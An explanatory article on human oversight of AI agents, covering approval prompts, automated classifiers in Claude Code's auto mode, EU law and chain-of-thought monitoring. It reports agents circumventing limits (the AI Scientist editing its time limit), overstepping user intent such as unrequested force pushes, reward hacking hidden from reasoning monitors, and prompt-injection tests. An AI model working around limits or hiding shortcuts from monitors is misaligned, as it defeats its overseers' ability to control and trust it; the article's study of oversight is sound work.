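# Human oversight of AI agents: monitoring, auditing and overriding

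## What overseeing an AI agent involves

Human oversight of AI agents means watching what they do, checking their decisions, and correcting or stopping them when they go wrong. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a company database. It can send an email or edit a file itself, whereas a chatbot's answer changes nothing until a person acts on it. Programmers were the first to use agents in large numbers. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of 998,481 actions by agents running on its Claude models, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, with customer service, sales and finance far behind.

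*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, defines oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, usually while they run, to reduce risk sufficiently. The overseer is the person responsible for this. With agents, the overseer is often also the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this double role as awkward because the user must police the agent while trying to get a job done.

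### From a goal to a tool call

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of someone asking an agent to submit receipts from a business trip. A language model turns the request into a plan to transcribe each photo, extract the vendor and amount, assign a category, and submit the claim through the company's expense system. The agent carries out the plan through tool calls, which are single actions such as opening an image or submitting a form. After each call, it reads the result and adjusts. If the expense system flags the hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap, the agent might pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again. The agent's trace is the record of its steps, tool calls, results and written reasoning.

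The model works within what Anthropic calls a harness, a set of instructions and rules such as "flag anything over a hundred dollars". The environment determines which files and systems the agent can reach. Such rules, permissions and budgets make up the agent's operating limits.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that people who use AI agents delegate discretion as well as action, because the agent decides how to reach the goal. They call the difference between what the user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap".

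An agent filing a traveller's expenses can make mistakes in interpreting the request, planning the work or carrying it out. "Submit my receipts" does not specify whether to include minibar charges, so the agent has to decide and may choose wrongly. Its plan may then omit a step that the traveller thought too obvious to mention, such as checking whether the company card has already paid for the hotel. Even with a sound plan, the agent may misread $18.50 as $1,850 or file a claim twice because the first attempt timed out.

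An agent that runs into a limit may find a way around it instead of respecting it. For example, it might split a hotel bill into two smaller claims that each fall under the cap. Sakana AI encountered a similar problem while testing its AI Scientist, a 2024 system for automating research. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

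### Before, during and after the work

Passi and Singh divide the overseer's work into steering before the agent starts, monitoring while it runs, and auditing after it finishes.

Steering means setting limits and giving directions. The traveller can restrict the agent to one folder, require confirmation before it submits any claim, and explain that the minibar is a private expense. The biologists debated how much to spell out. A sparse prompt left the agent to supply the method, which made its wrong assumptions easy to see, while a detailed prompt risked doing the scientific work for it. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt and cost more to run with the detailed one. Having to write down every step also removes much of the reason for delegating.

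Monitoring means following the agent's trace, approving intermediate steps and halting the run if it goes wrong. An agent produces text faster than anyone can read it, so Passi and Singh favour a few telling cues over a complete record. In one laboratory task, an agent had to label when a walking fruit fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lead researcher could glance at two plotted lines and see whether the data still looked like walking. The plot would not reveal every error, however. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, and an agent that overlooks the difference attaches every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks fine. The team studied the runs only afterwards, so the case illustrates what a monitor might look for.

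Auditing is a systematic check of past actions or decisions against a stated standard. The same laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly's track to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the true average, so the numbers fell within tolerance and the run passed. The team discovered that the answer was "numerically right but methodologically wrong" only by retracing the agent's steps. Retracing steps is slow, though. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long.

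### What an overseer needs

Passi and Singh hold that oversight under any of these practices works only if four conditions are met. The overseer needs adequate knowledge of what the agent can and cannot do, including how it tends to fail. They need sufficient observation of its actions, including the intermediate steps and the final output. They need meaningful control over what it may access or change and when it must ask first. Finally, they need to intervene in time. An intervention is any human act that changes what a running agent does, from a correction to a shutdown.

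Intervention depends on the other three conditions. A traveller who doesn't know that the agent is filing duplicates will not press the pause button. Passi and Singh observe that builders nonetheless put most of their effort into intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a readable account of what the agent has done. They therefore address their recommendations to builders and deployers rather than to users.

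Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, had earlier proposed a different set of four conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first two overlap with Passi and Singh's conditions. Causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects, covers control and intervention. Epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and know what would avert it, covers knowledge and observation. Self-control and fitting intentions have no counterpart in Passi and Singh's set because they concern the person rather than the equipment. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Oversight can then fail even if every screen and stop button works. Intentions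 matter for overseeing AI agents too, because the overseer is often a user who mainly wants the claim paid.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the agent cannot proceed without them, usually because a permission prompt pauses it until a reviewer approves or rejects its next action. A person is on the loop when the agent proceeds by default while they watch, with the power to interrupt it or reverse what it has done. If the overseer leaves for lunch, an agent that needs approval stops at the next prompt, while an agent under observation keeps working. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of oversight interfaces, calls being in the loop "constitutive", since the process yields no output without the person, and being on the loop "corrective", terms it borrows from the researchers Baum and Laux.

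People are out of the loop when they can neither approve nor interrupt the work and learn of it afterwards, if at all. This can be a deliberate choice, or it can happen gradually, which automation researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. According to Mitchell and colleagues, operators who slip from taking part to passively receiving information lose track of the situation and then cope badly when they have to step in. A user who clicks "approve" forty times without reading is only nominally in the loop.

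The phrase "human in the loop" can therefore describe several different tasks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists seven, from setting the goal and approving the plan to inspecting the result or investigating an incident, and the person sees different information in each. Someone who approves the plan for the receipts cannot catch the misread amount in a later tool call. Usage figures can be just as imprecise. Anthropic found that 73% of the tool calls in its sample appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way". Claude classified each call separately, and the figure does not measure how closely anyone was looking.

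The idea of supervising automation by degrees comes from undersea robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how a person should control a remote vehicle and its mechanical arms when a computer could do part of the job, and they set out ten levels of automation. At level one the person does everything. At level five the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level six it announces the action in time for the person to stop it. These two levels roughly match the modern distinction between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. At level ten the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. An AI agent can operate at several levels, because users can let it read a calendar freely but require approval for each invitation it sends.

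### Errors, and whether anyone can undo them

Whoever checks an agent's actions can make two kinds of error. A miss lets a harmful action through, and a false alarm stops a harmless one. This distinction comes from signal detection theory, the study of how people and instruments tell a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to oversight.

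Suppose an agent files 1,000 claims and five are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything makes the right decision 995 times but catches no errors, so a high rate of correct decisions is not evidence of good oversight when errors are rare. A stricter reviewer might catch four of the five errors but also hold up 200 correct claims. Stricter review misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms, and reducing both requires better information or more skill. The same applies to an automated check, a program (often another AI model) that allows or blocks an agent's actions before they run. The check can also pass a doubtful case to a person, which is called escalation.

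Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes people more likely to miss the system's errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, gives a medical example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggested ratings in front of them. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

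Laziness only partly explains why overseers stop paying attention. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to direct one's attention elsewhere when a system is reliable, and that a long period without problems then breeds "learned carelessness". If they are right, people can become worse at overseeing an agent as it becomes more reliable. Mitchell and colleagues trace this worry to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more the machine does, the less prepared the operator is for the moment when it fails. Other people trust a system too little, or themselves too much, and override it when it was correct. An override is an intervention that replaces, reverses or disregards the agent's decision.

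How much harm a missed error causes depends on whether anyone can repair the damage. *Revisable by Design* (2026) formally defines an action as reversible if a second action can return the world to how it was before the first. An action is irreversible if no remedy exists or the remedy costs too much. The condition about cost makes the boundary partly a matter of judgement. Actions that only read information change nothing, so they need no undoing. In the expense example, the agent can delete a draft claim, but it cannot unsend a message to the finance department.

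Whether an action can be undone also depends on the circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, ran controlled experiments with files, databases, web browsers and the version-control program Git, and found that recovery depended on whether the earlier state had been saved and on what had changed since. For example, the same tool call can delete a file that has a backup or one that doesn't. Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample appeared irreversible therefore calls for some caution, because Claude judged each call in isolation. The percentage also doesn't measure how much harm a call does when it goes wrong.

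### Three views of who should do the work

The debate is over who should supervise AI agents. Hardly anyone in it proposes leaving them unsupervised, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

- On the approval view, a person should say yes to each consequential action before the agent takes it.
- On the exceptions view, an automated check should screen the agent's actions and escalate to people only what it cannot safely settle.
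- On the organisational view, the companies that build and deploy agents should answer for oversight, because users cannot supervise a system whose design gives them neither the information nor the authority to do so.

Under the approval view, oversight depends on reviewers who catch an agent's errors and still read its requests after the fiftieth prompt, so how often the agent asks and at which step both matter. Under the exceptions view, it depends on a check that misses few problems, since no person will see the actions it passes. It also depends on people who know when to step in and whose overrides improve on the agent's decisions. Under the organisational view, it depends on whether companies can audit those decisions for accuracy and fairness, and whether the systems they build let anyone stop an agent before it does something irreversible.

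## The case for a person approving consequential actions

One argument for requiring a person's approval is that it is part of what makes a decision legitimate, much as a contract needs a signature from someone entitled to sign it. Even if an agent made better loan decisions than a bank's own staff, an applicant it turned down might still want to put their side to someone with the authority to change the answer, and the bank might want a loan officer to be the one who commits its money.

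Users also have authority over their own everyday tasks. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology company use a web agent for tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium tickets. The participants' idea of a correct result was partly subjective and often changed during the task. The researchers concluded that user review will probably remain important even as models improve. A better model may make fewer mistakes when buying museum tickets, but it can't decide which day a family would prefer to go.

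Approval also links an action to a named person. If a payment goes to the wrong supplier, the approval record shows who agreed to it and what they saw at the time. Reviewers who know this have a reason to read a request before approving it. Holding them responsible is fair only if they had the knowledge, information and control that Passi and Singh list as conditions of oversight. A reviewer who saw only "Allow this action?" cannot reasonably be held responsible for the payment.

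The strongest argument for requiring approval is that a person can stop a harmful action before it happens. If an agent emails a confidential file to a client, an audit the following week may explain why, but the client will still have the file. A person who reviews the message first can refuse to send it. Reviewers also have more information just before an irreversible action than at the start of the task. The agent has usually finished searching and drafting by then, so they can see the recipient, amount and date instead of guessing at them.

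### From the plan to the permission prompt

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, includes approval steps at several points in a task. A lead agent called the Orchestrator plans the work and assigns the steps to other agents that browse the web, write code or manage files (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). In one of the paper's examples, an employee needs a seat on the next day's shuttle to work.

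The Orchestrator first asks a question if the request is unclear, then displays a plan as a list of steps in ordinary English. The employee can rewrite a step or type a message asking for a change, perhaps to correct the booking link or the pick-up spot. Nothing runs until they accept the plan. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as Python programs, which would have been more flexible but harder for users to understand.

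Once the plan is running, the employee sees a text trace on one side of the screen, with the plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions. The other side has a live view of the agent's browser and a series of screenshots. An icon beside an action brings up the matching screenshot, so the employee can check what was on the page when the agent clicked. They can pause the run at any time, or take over the browser, choose a different seat, and hand control back.

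Permission prompts come from the action guard, a component that screens every action before it runs. The developer labels each type of action in advance according to whether it can be undone. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so it runs automatically, while uploading a file always is and needs the user's approval. Clicking a button might open a menu or buy a ticket, so it is labelled "maybe irreversible", and a language model decides for each click whether to ask the user. If the user lists the websites that the agent may visit, it also needs permission to visit any others.

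Irreversibility is only one possible reason to require a person's approval. Singapore's government, in its framework for AI agents, also asks organisations to consider high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. The wider list makes sense for decisions such as rejecting a job applicant, because the employer could reverse the rejection the next day but the applicant may never know to challenge it.

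### What a person agrees to

Accepting the shuttle plan settles which site the agent will use and where the employee will board, but leaves the individual clicks to the agent. Approving a single command settles one action in detail, such as booking a particular seat at a particular price. By then, the reviewer may have little sense of how it fits into the rest of the task.

Approving a plan and approving an action catch different errors. Mozannar and colleagues imagine someone who asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. A plan to look on Amazon seems reasonable, but a user who knows that Microsoft officially sells the charger only on its own site can correct the plan before the search begins. At checkout, the wrong charger might look ordinary. With the museum tickets, the plan to "buy tickets from the museum's official website" is sound, but the agent could still select the wrong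 day, and only someone looking at the booking could notice.

Magentic-UI therefore asks for approval at both stages. The action guard stays on after the user accepts a plan, so the agent still needs approval before it pays. If the Orchestrator finds partway through that the plan no longer works, it has to return to the user with a new one.

Plan approval is the less demanding of the two because it happens once, at the start. Some tasks run for hours, and Mozannar and colleagues point out that clearing up a misunderstanding beforehand takes far less work than correcting it afterwards. They also expect users who have agreed to a plan to monitor the work less closely. That saves effort but makes a departure from the plan more likely to go unnoticed unless it triggers a prompt.

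An approval should cover only what the reviewer saw. If an agent asks to buy tickets for $40 and the price rises to $60 before the reviewer responds, the system should ask again. The available responses also matter. Magentic-UI's prompts accept a yes or a no, while LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the reviewer edit the proposed tool call, so a reviewer who spots a wrong date can correct it without sending the agent back to try again.

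None of this helps if the reviewer doesn't spot the date. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants in their study often missed small errors that spoiled the result.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems only. These are safety-related systems in products that already have their own EU safety rules, and systems used in eight sensitive areas, including education and the administration of justice. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, observe that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. An agent that books shuttles almost certainly falls outside Article 14, while one that screens job applicants probably falls within it.

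The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to give overseers a set of abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". For a hiring agent, these abilities might work as follows.

- The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do. A recruiter might need to know that the agent reads scanned CVs badly.
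- They must be able to monitor its operation and detect anomalies, such as a sudden run of rejections for graduates of one university.
- They must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is weaker than a duty to resist it, since a recruiter can know about the tendency and still give in to it.
- They must be able to interpret the output correctly. If the agent gives an applicant 80, the recruiter has to know whether that is a rank, a percentage or a prediction.
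- They must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For a reviewer, this includes the power to reject what the agent proposes.
- They must be able to intervene or press a stop button that brings the system to a halt in a safe state, although an agent that has sent half its rejection letters may not have one.

The provision on automation bias has drawn particular criticism. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, finds that the Act concentrates on providers and does too little about design and working conditions, which also cause the bias. For example, a recruiter who has to review 300 applications by Friday will probably rely on the agent even if the instruction manual advises against it.

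Article 14 gives overseers the power to step in, but it doesn't oblige a recruiter to approve each rejection. Oversight measures need only suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the duties on deployers, the organisations that use a system, are even weaker. Deployers must assign oversight to competent people, but the Act does not clearly require them to adopt the oversight measures the provider specifies.

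The EU AI Act comes closest to the view that a person should approve consequential actions in its rule on remote biometric identification, which covers uses such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

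Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring. For high-risk systems in regulated products, it postponed the date by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said that the technical standards and the national bodies responsible for checking compliance were not ready in time. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

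Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. It can provide that intervention after the decision, so Article 22 doesn't always require a person to approve the decision beforehand.

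A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person is involved at the end of the process. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that supplied credit scores to banks, which then decided on loans. The court treated the score itself as the decision because, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, it relied on a finding that banks drew "strongly" on the scores and refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which protects people whether or not they invoke it. By the court's reasoning about the scores, an agent's recommendations may still count as automated decisions if a loan officer approves nearly all of them. The UK's version of the law, in *Section 4A Automated individual decision-making*, explicitly treats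 a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement".

Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed amending it in a separate package of digital reforms. The campaign group EDRi said in *The Digital Omnibus* that the proposal would weaken the article, and reported in spring 2026 that an early compromise draft among member states had dropped the proposed amendment. In October, the member states agreed on a position for talks with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

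### Whether approval can keep up

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that people can oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, especially when agents interact with one another. They consider it naive to assume, as Article 14 does, that an overseer can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. They add that oversight is expensive and undermines an agent's main attraction, its ability to work on its own.

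The objection is weaker if only consequential actions need approval. It would be decisive if a person had to approve everything, because ten agents making 100 tool calls an hour each would produce a prompt every 3.6 seconds. As a rough guide, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions in its sample appeared irreversible. At that rate, the same ten agents would produce eight prompts an hour, which one person could plausibly read with care. The true number would be higher, because some reversible actions are also consequential. Even at that rate, a thousand agents would produce 800 prompts an hour, and the company would have to hire more reviewers or ask for approval less often.

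An international group of researchers, companies and officials that met in Singapore in May 2026 accepted that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. The group favoured requiring a person's approval at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. The organisation can combine these approvals with live monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems. It should not give the agent autonomy by default, but can relax the approval requirements if the agent proves reliable.

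OpenAI said that oversight of Operator, its web-browsing agent, varied with the task. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks altogether. Relaxing oversight as an agent gains experience is harder to do well than varying it by task, because a good record is mainly evidence about the same kind of work. For example, an agent that has bought a hundred train tickets without a mistake has shown little about whether it can negotiate a lease.

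Requiring approval only for consequential actions also fails to catch small actions whose harm adds up. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and by the end of the month the business had lost money. No single sale would have seemed worth a manager's time. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters gave away a PlayStation 5, which a permission prompt might well have prevented. A limit on total losses would have worked better for the discounts, with the agent pausing for approval once it reached the limit.

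Limiting approval to consequential actions also requires someone or something to identify them. Magentic-UI's developers could decide this in advance for scrolling and uploading, but web agents do much of their work by clicking buttons, and a language model decides which of those clicks are consequential. If the model mistakes "Confirm booking" for a harmless click, the employee is never asked to approve it.

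## The case for automated checks with people handling exceptions

The language model in Magentic-UI decides only whether to ask the user about a click. Supporters of the exceptions view would let a model settle most cases and leave people only the ones it can't. Anthropic has put this view into practice in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argued that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which doesn't require a person to approve every action.

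Claude Code's users approve 97% of the permission prompts they receive, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, which partly explains the high approval rate, but Anthropic suspects that many users click without reading. Others avoid the prompts by using a mode that bypasses permission checks, as happens at the start of a quarter of interactive sessions. For those users, the realistic alternative to an automated check is no check.

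Automated checks avoid the lapses in attention that come with boredom. In Anthropic's own test, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while paid testers rejected 13.6%, and its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer. Auto mode also lets a programmer start a long task and leave the desk. Anthropic reports that business customers who use it complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project), although teams that adopt a new tool early may differ from other teams in other ways.

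Anthropic also advises policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action, because it expects this to create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in this advice, since an agent that keeps stopping for approval is less useful to its customers. Its case therefore needs evidence that automated checks work and that people still step in when they should.

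### How auto mode handles a tool call

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug and "clean up the pull request". The agent reads some files, edits two of them and runs the tests. It then tries a force push, a command that overwrites the project's shared history and can destroy a colleague's work.

According to Anthropic's product documentation, each of these tool calls goes through a fixed sequence that starts with permission rules. The programmer or their employer can write rules that allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt, and a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode. Auto mode ignores some of the broadest permissions, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program, because they could let through nearly any harmful command.

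If no rule settles the matter, the agent can generally read files and edit those in the project folder without further review. The programmer can inspect and reverse the edits later. Most other actions, including the force push, go to the automated check, a second AI model called the classifier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second examines the same material again and reasons about it in writing. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls, but adding the second reduced that to 0.4%.

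The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user wanted, and the miss rate on these rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but allowed the action on weak evidence of consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the pull request" as permission for the force push, although the programmer never mentioned one.

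Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine cases, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so nobody knows how the classifier would do on actions that everyone overlooked. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic has since used some of them to strengthen it. The miss rate across the full set then fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were deliberately malicious and that the 7% doesn't describe ordinary use.

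The classifier also relies on a list of what belongs to the user's organisation. By default, this list contains the working folder and the project's existing online copies. An administrator can add other storage, websites and code repositories. Anthropic warns that the classifier treats any destination outside the list as a possible leak. A company that forgets to add its own file server will therefore get more false alarms.

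### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks the force push, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. Claude might add a new change on top of the old ones and leave the history intact. The programmer sees a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list.

Sending the problem back to the agent first keeps false alarms manageable. A thousand agents each making 100 tool calls an hour would set off about 400 false alarms an hour, even at a false alarm rate of 0.4%. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to retry only once, while sending each one to a person would bring back much of the interruption that auto mode is supposed to remove.

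Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Repeated blocks may mean that the agent is trying to do something the user doesn't want, or that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

This escalation depends on someone being there to respond. Programmers can also run Claude Code from a script, with no screen to show a prompt on. Auto mode originally ended such a run when it reached either limit. Anthropic says that in the current version, the blocked action doesn't run but Claude keeps working.

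The programmer can clear many blocks by giving specific permission in the conversation. For a force-push, the message must name the branch, the line of work that the command would overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. The permission normally covers one action. The programmer can also restrict the agent by writing "don't push", and the classifier then blocks pushes until they say otherwise. However, Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the instruction, so a written rule is safer.

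Anthropic calls its strictest category "hard denies". It covers data exfiltration, which is sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The classifier should never approve such an action, even if the user asks, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own prohibitions. Some other actions always require a person's decision. For example, if the maker of an external tool marks it as requiring the user's direct consent, auto mode shows a prompt.

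### From an option to the default

Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the mode as a middle option between frequent approvals and skipping every check. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans the following week. Recent versions of Claude Code also start in auto mode for large business customers. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode.

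People who have chosen another mode can keep it. A default matters most to people who never open the settings, and many of them have probably never thought about which actions they would want to approve.

Even so, Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers depend on. The classifier blocks many such changes by default, including releasing software to customers and altering a production database, but it can miss one. For the most consequential actions, this advice is close to the approval view. Anthropic and supporters of that view still disagree about everything else an agent does, and about whether users will notice when a routine job becomes high-stakes.

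### How people supervise in practice

Many Claude Code users had stopped approving individual actions well before auto mode became the default. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic looked at people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

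The more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving steps in advance to watching the work and stepping in. Someone who approves each command has little reason to interrupt, since they can reject the next one.

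This is the best evidence so far that people who stop approving actions don't necessarily stop supervising, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that Claude Code's settings at the time steered newcomers towards manual approval. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

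An interruption doesn't necessarily prevent harm, either. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help to continue alone. The study doesn't show how often users interrupted in time to prevent harm, or how often they should have interrupted and didn't.

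Watching also becomes harder as the work gets longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to follow, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. In a separate sample from other companies' agents, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude made the classifications and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

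Claude also stops on its own to ask for help. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), then to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), or ask for passwords or access (12%). Only 11% of the stops were to get approval before acting.

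Anthropic regards these stops as a form of oversight, and they fit well with having people handle exceptions because the agent brings a person the decisions it is unsure about. But an agent that confidently misreads a request has no reason to ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them, so the product may now produce fewer of these stops.

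All these figures come from one company, and the findings about approvals, interruptions and stops come from one product, which people use mostly for programming. An agent's programming work is unusually easy to supervise because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Checking a legal opinion drafted by an agent may take nearly as much expertise as writing one. A lawyer who copied the programmers' habits would have much less evidence for deciding whether to interrupt.

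### What a monitor can read

An automated check or a human overseer can look for problems in an agent's actions, the results it gets back, its written reasoning, and the model's internal activity, but any of these can fail to show a problem.

Actions are the most direct evidence, since a command to delete a database is dangerous whatever the agent's motive. Auto mode's classifier therefore relies on the tool calls and the user's messages. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that Claude can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming the user had implicitly agreed. When Anthropic added those explanations and the tool results, the classifier did worse on cases where Claude had overstepped.

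A harmful action can still look ordinary. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests. The download command looks routine, but the program it fetches steals the user's data. Willison prefers auto mode to constant prompts but doubts that any version of it could catch this. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

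The results of tool calls provide some of the missing context. If an agent cancels job 123, the results can show whether the agent looked up the number or made it up. But they are also the main route for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Anthropic therefore withholds the results from the classifier and accepts that the classifier can't always determine where the agent got a detail. A separate program scans the results and warns Claude about suspicious text before Claude reads them.

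Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test these defences with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with permission checks bypassed, so most of the protection in this test evidently came from the models themselves rather than the automated check. Willison wants more independent confirmation before he considers the problem solved.

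Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works through a problem, can reveal an intention before any action does. If an agent writes "the tests are too hard, so I'll make them always pass," its intent to cheat is clear, even though the edit alone might look like a repair. But Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Anthropic had already warned about incomplete reasoning in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025).

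Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a solution that earns a good score without properly doing the task. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

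The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any released model. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning them. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have reported an improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

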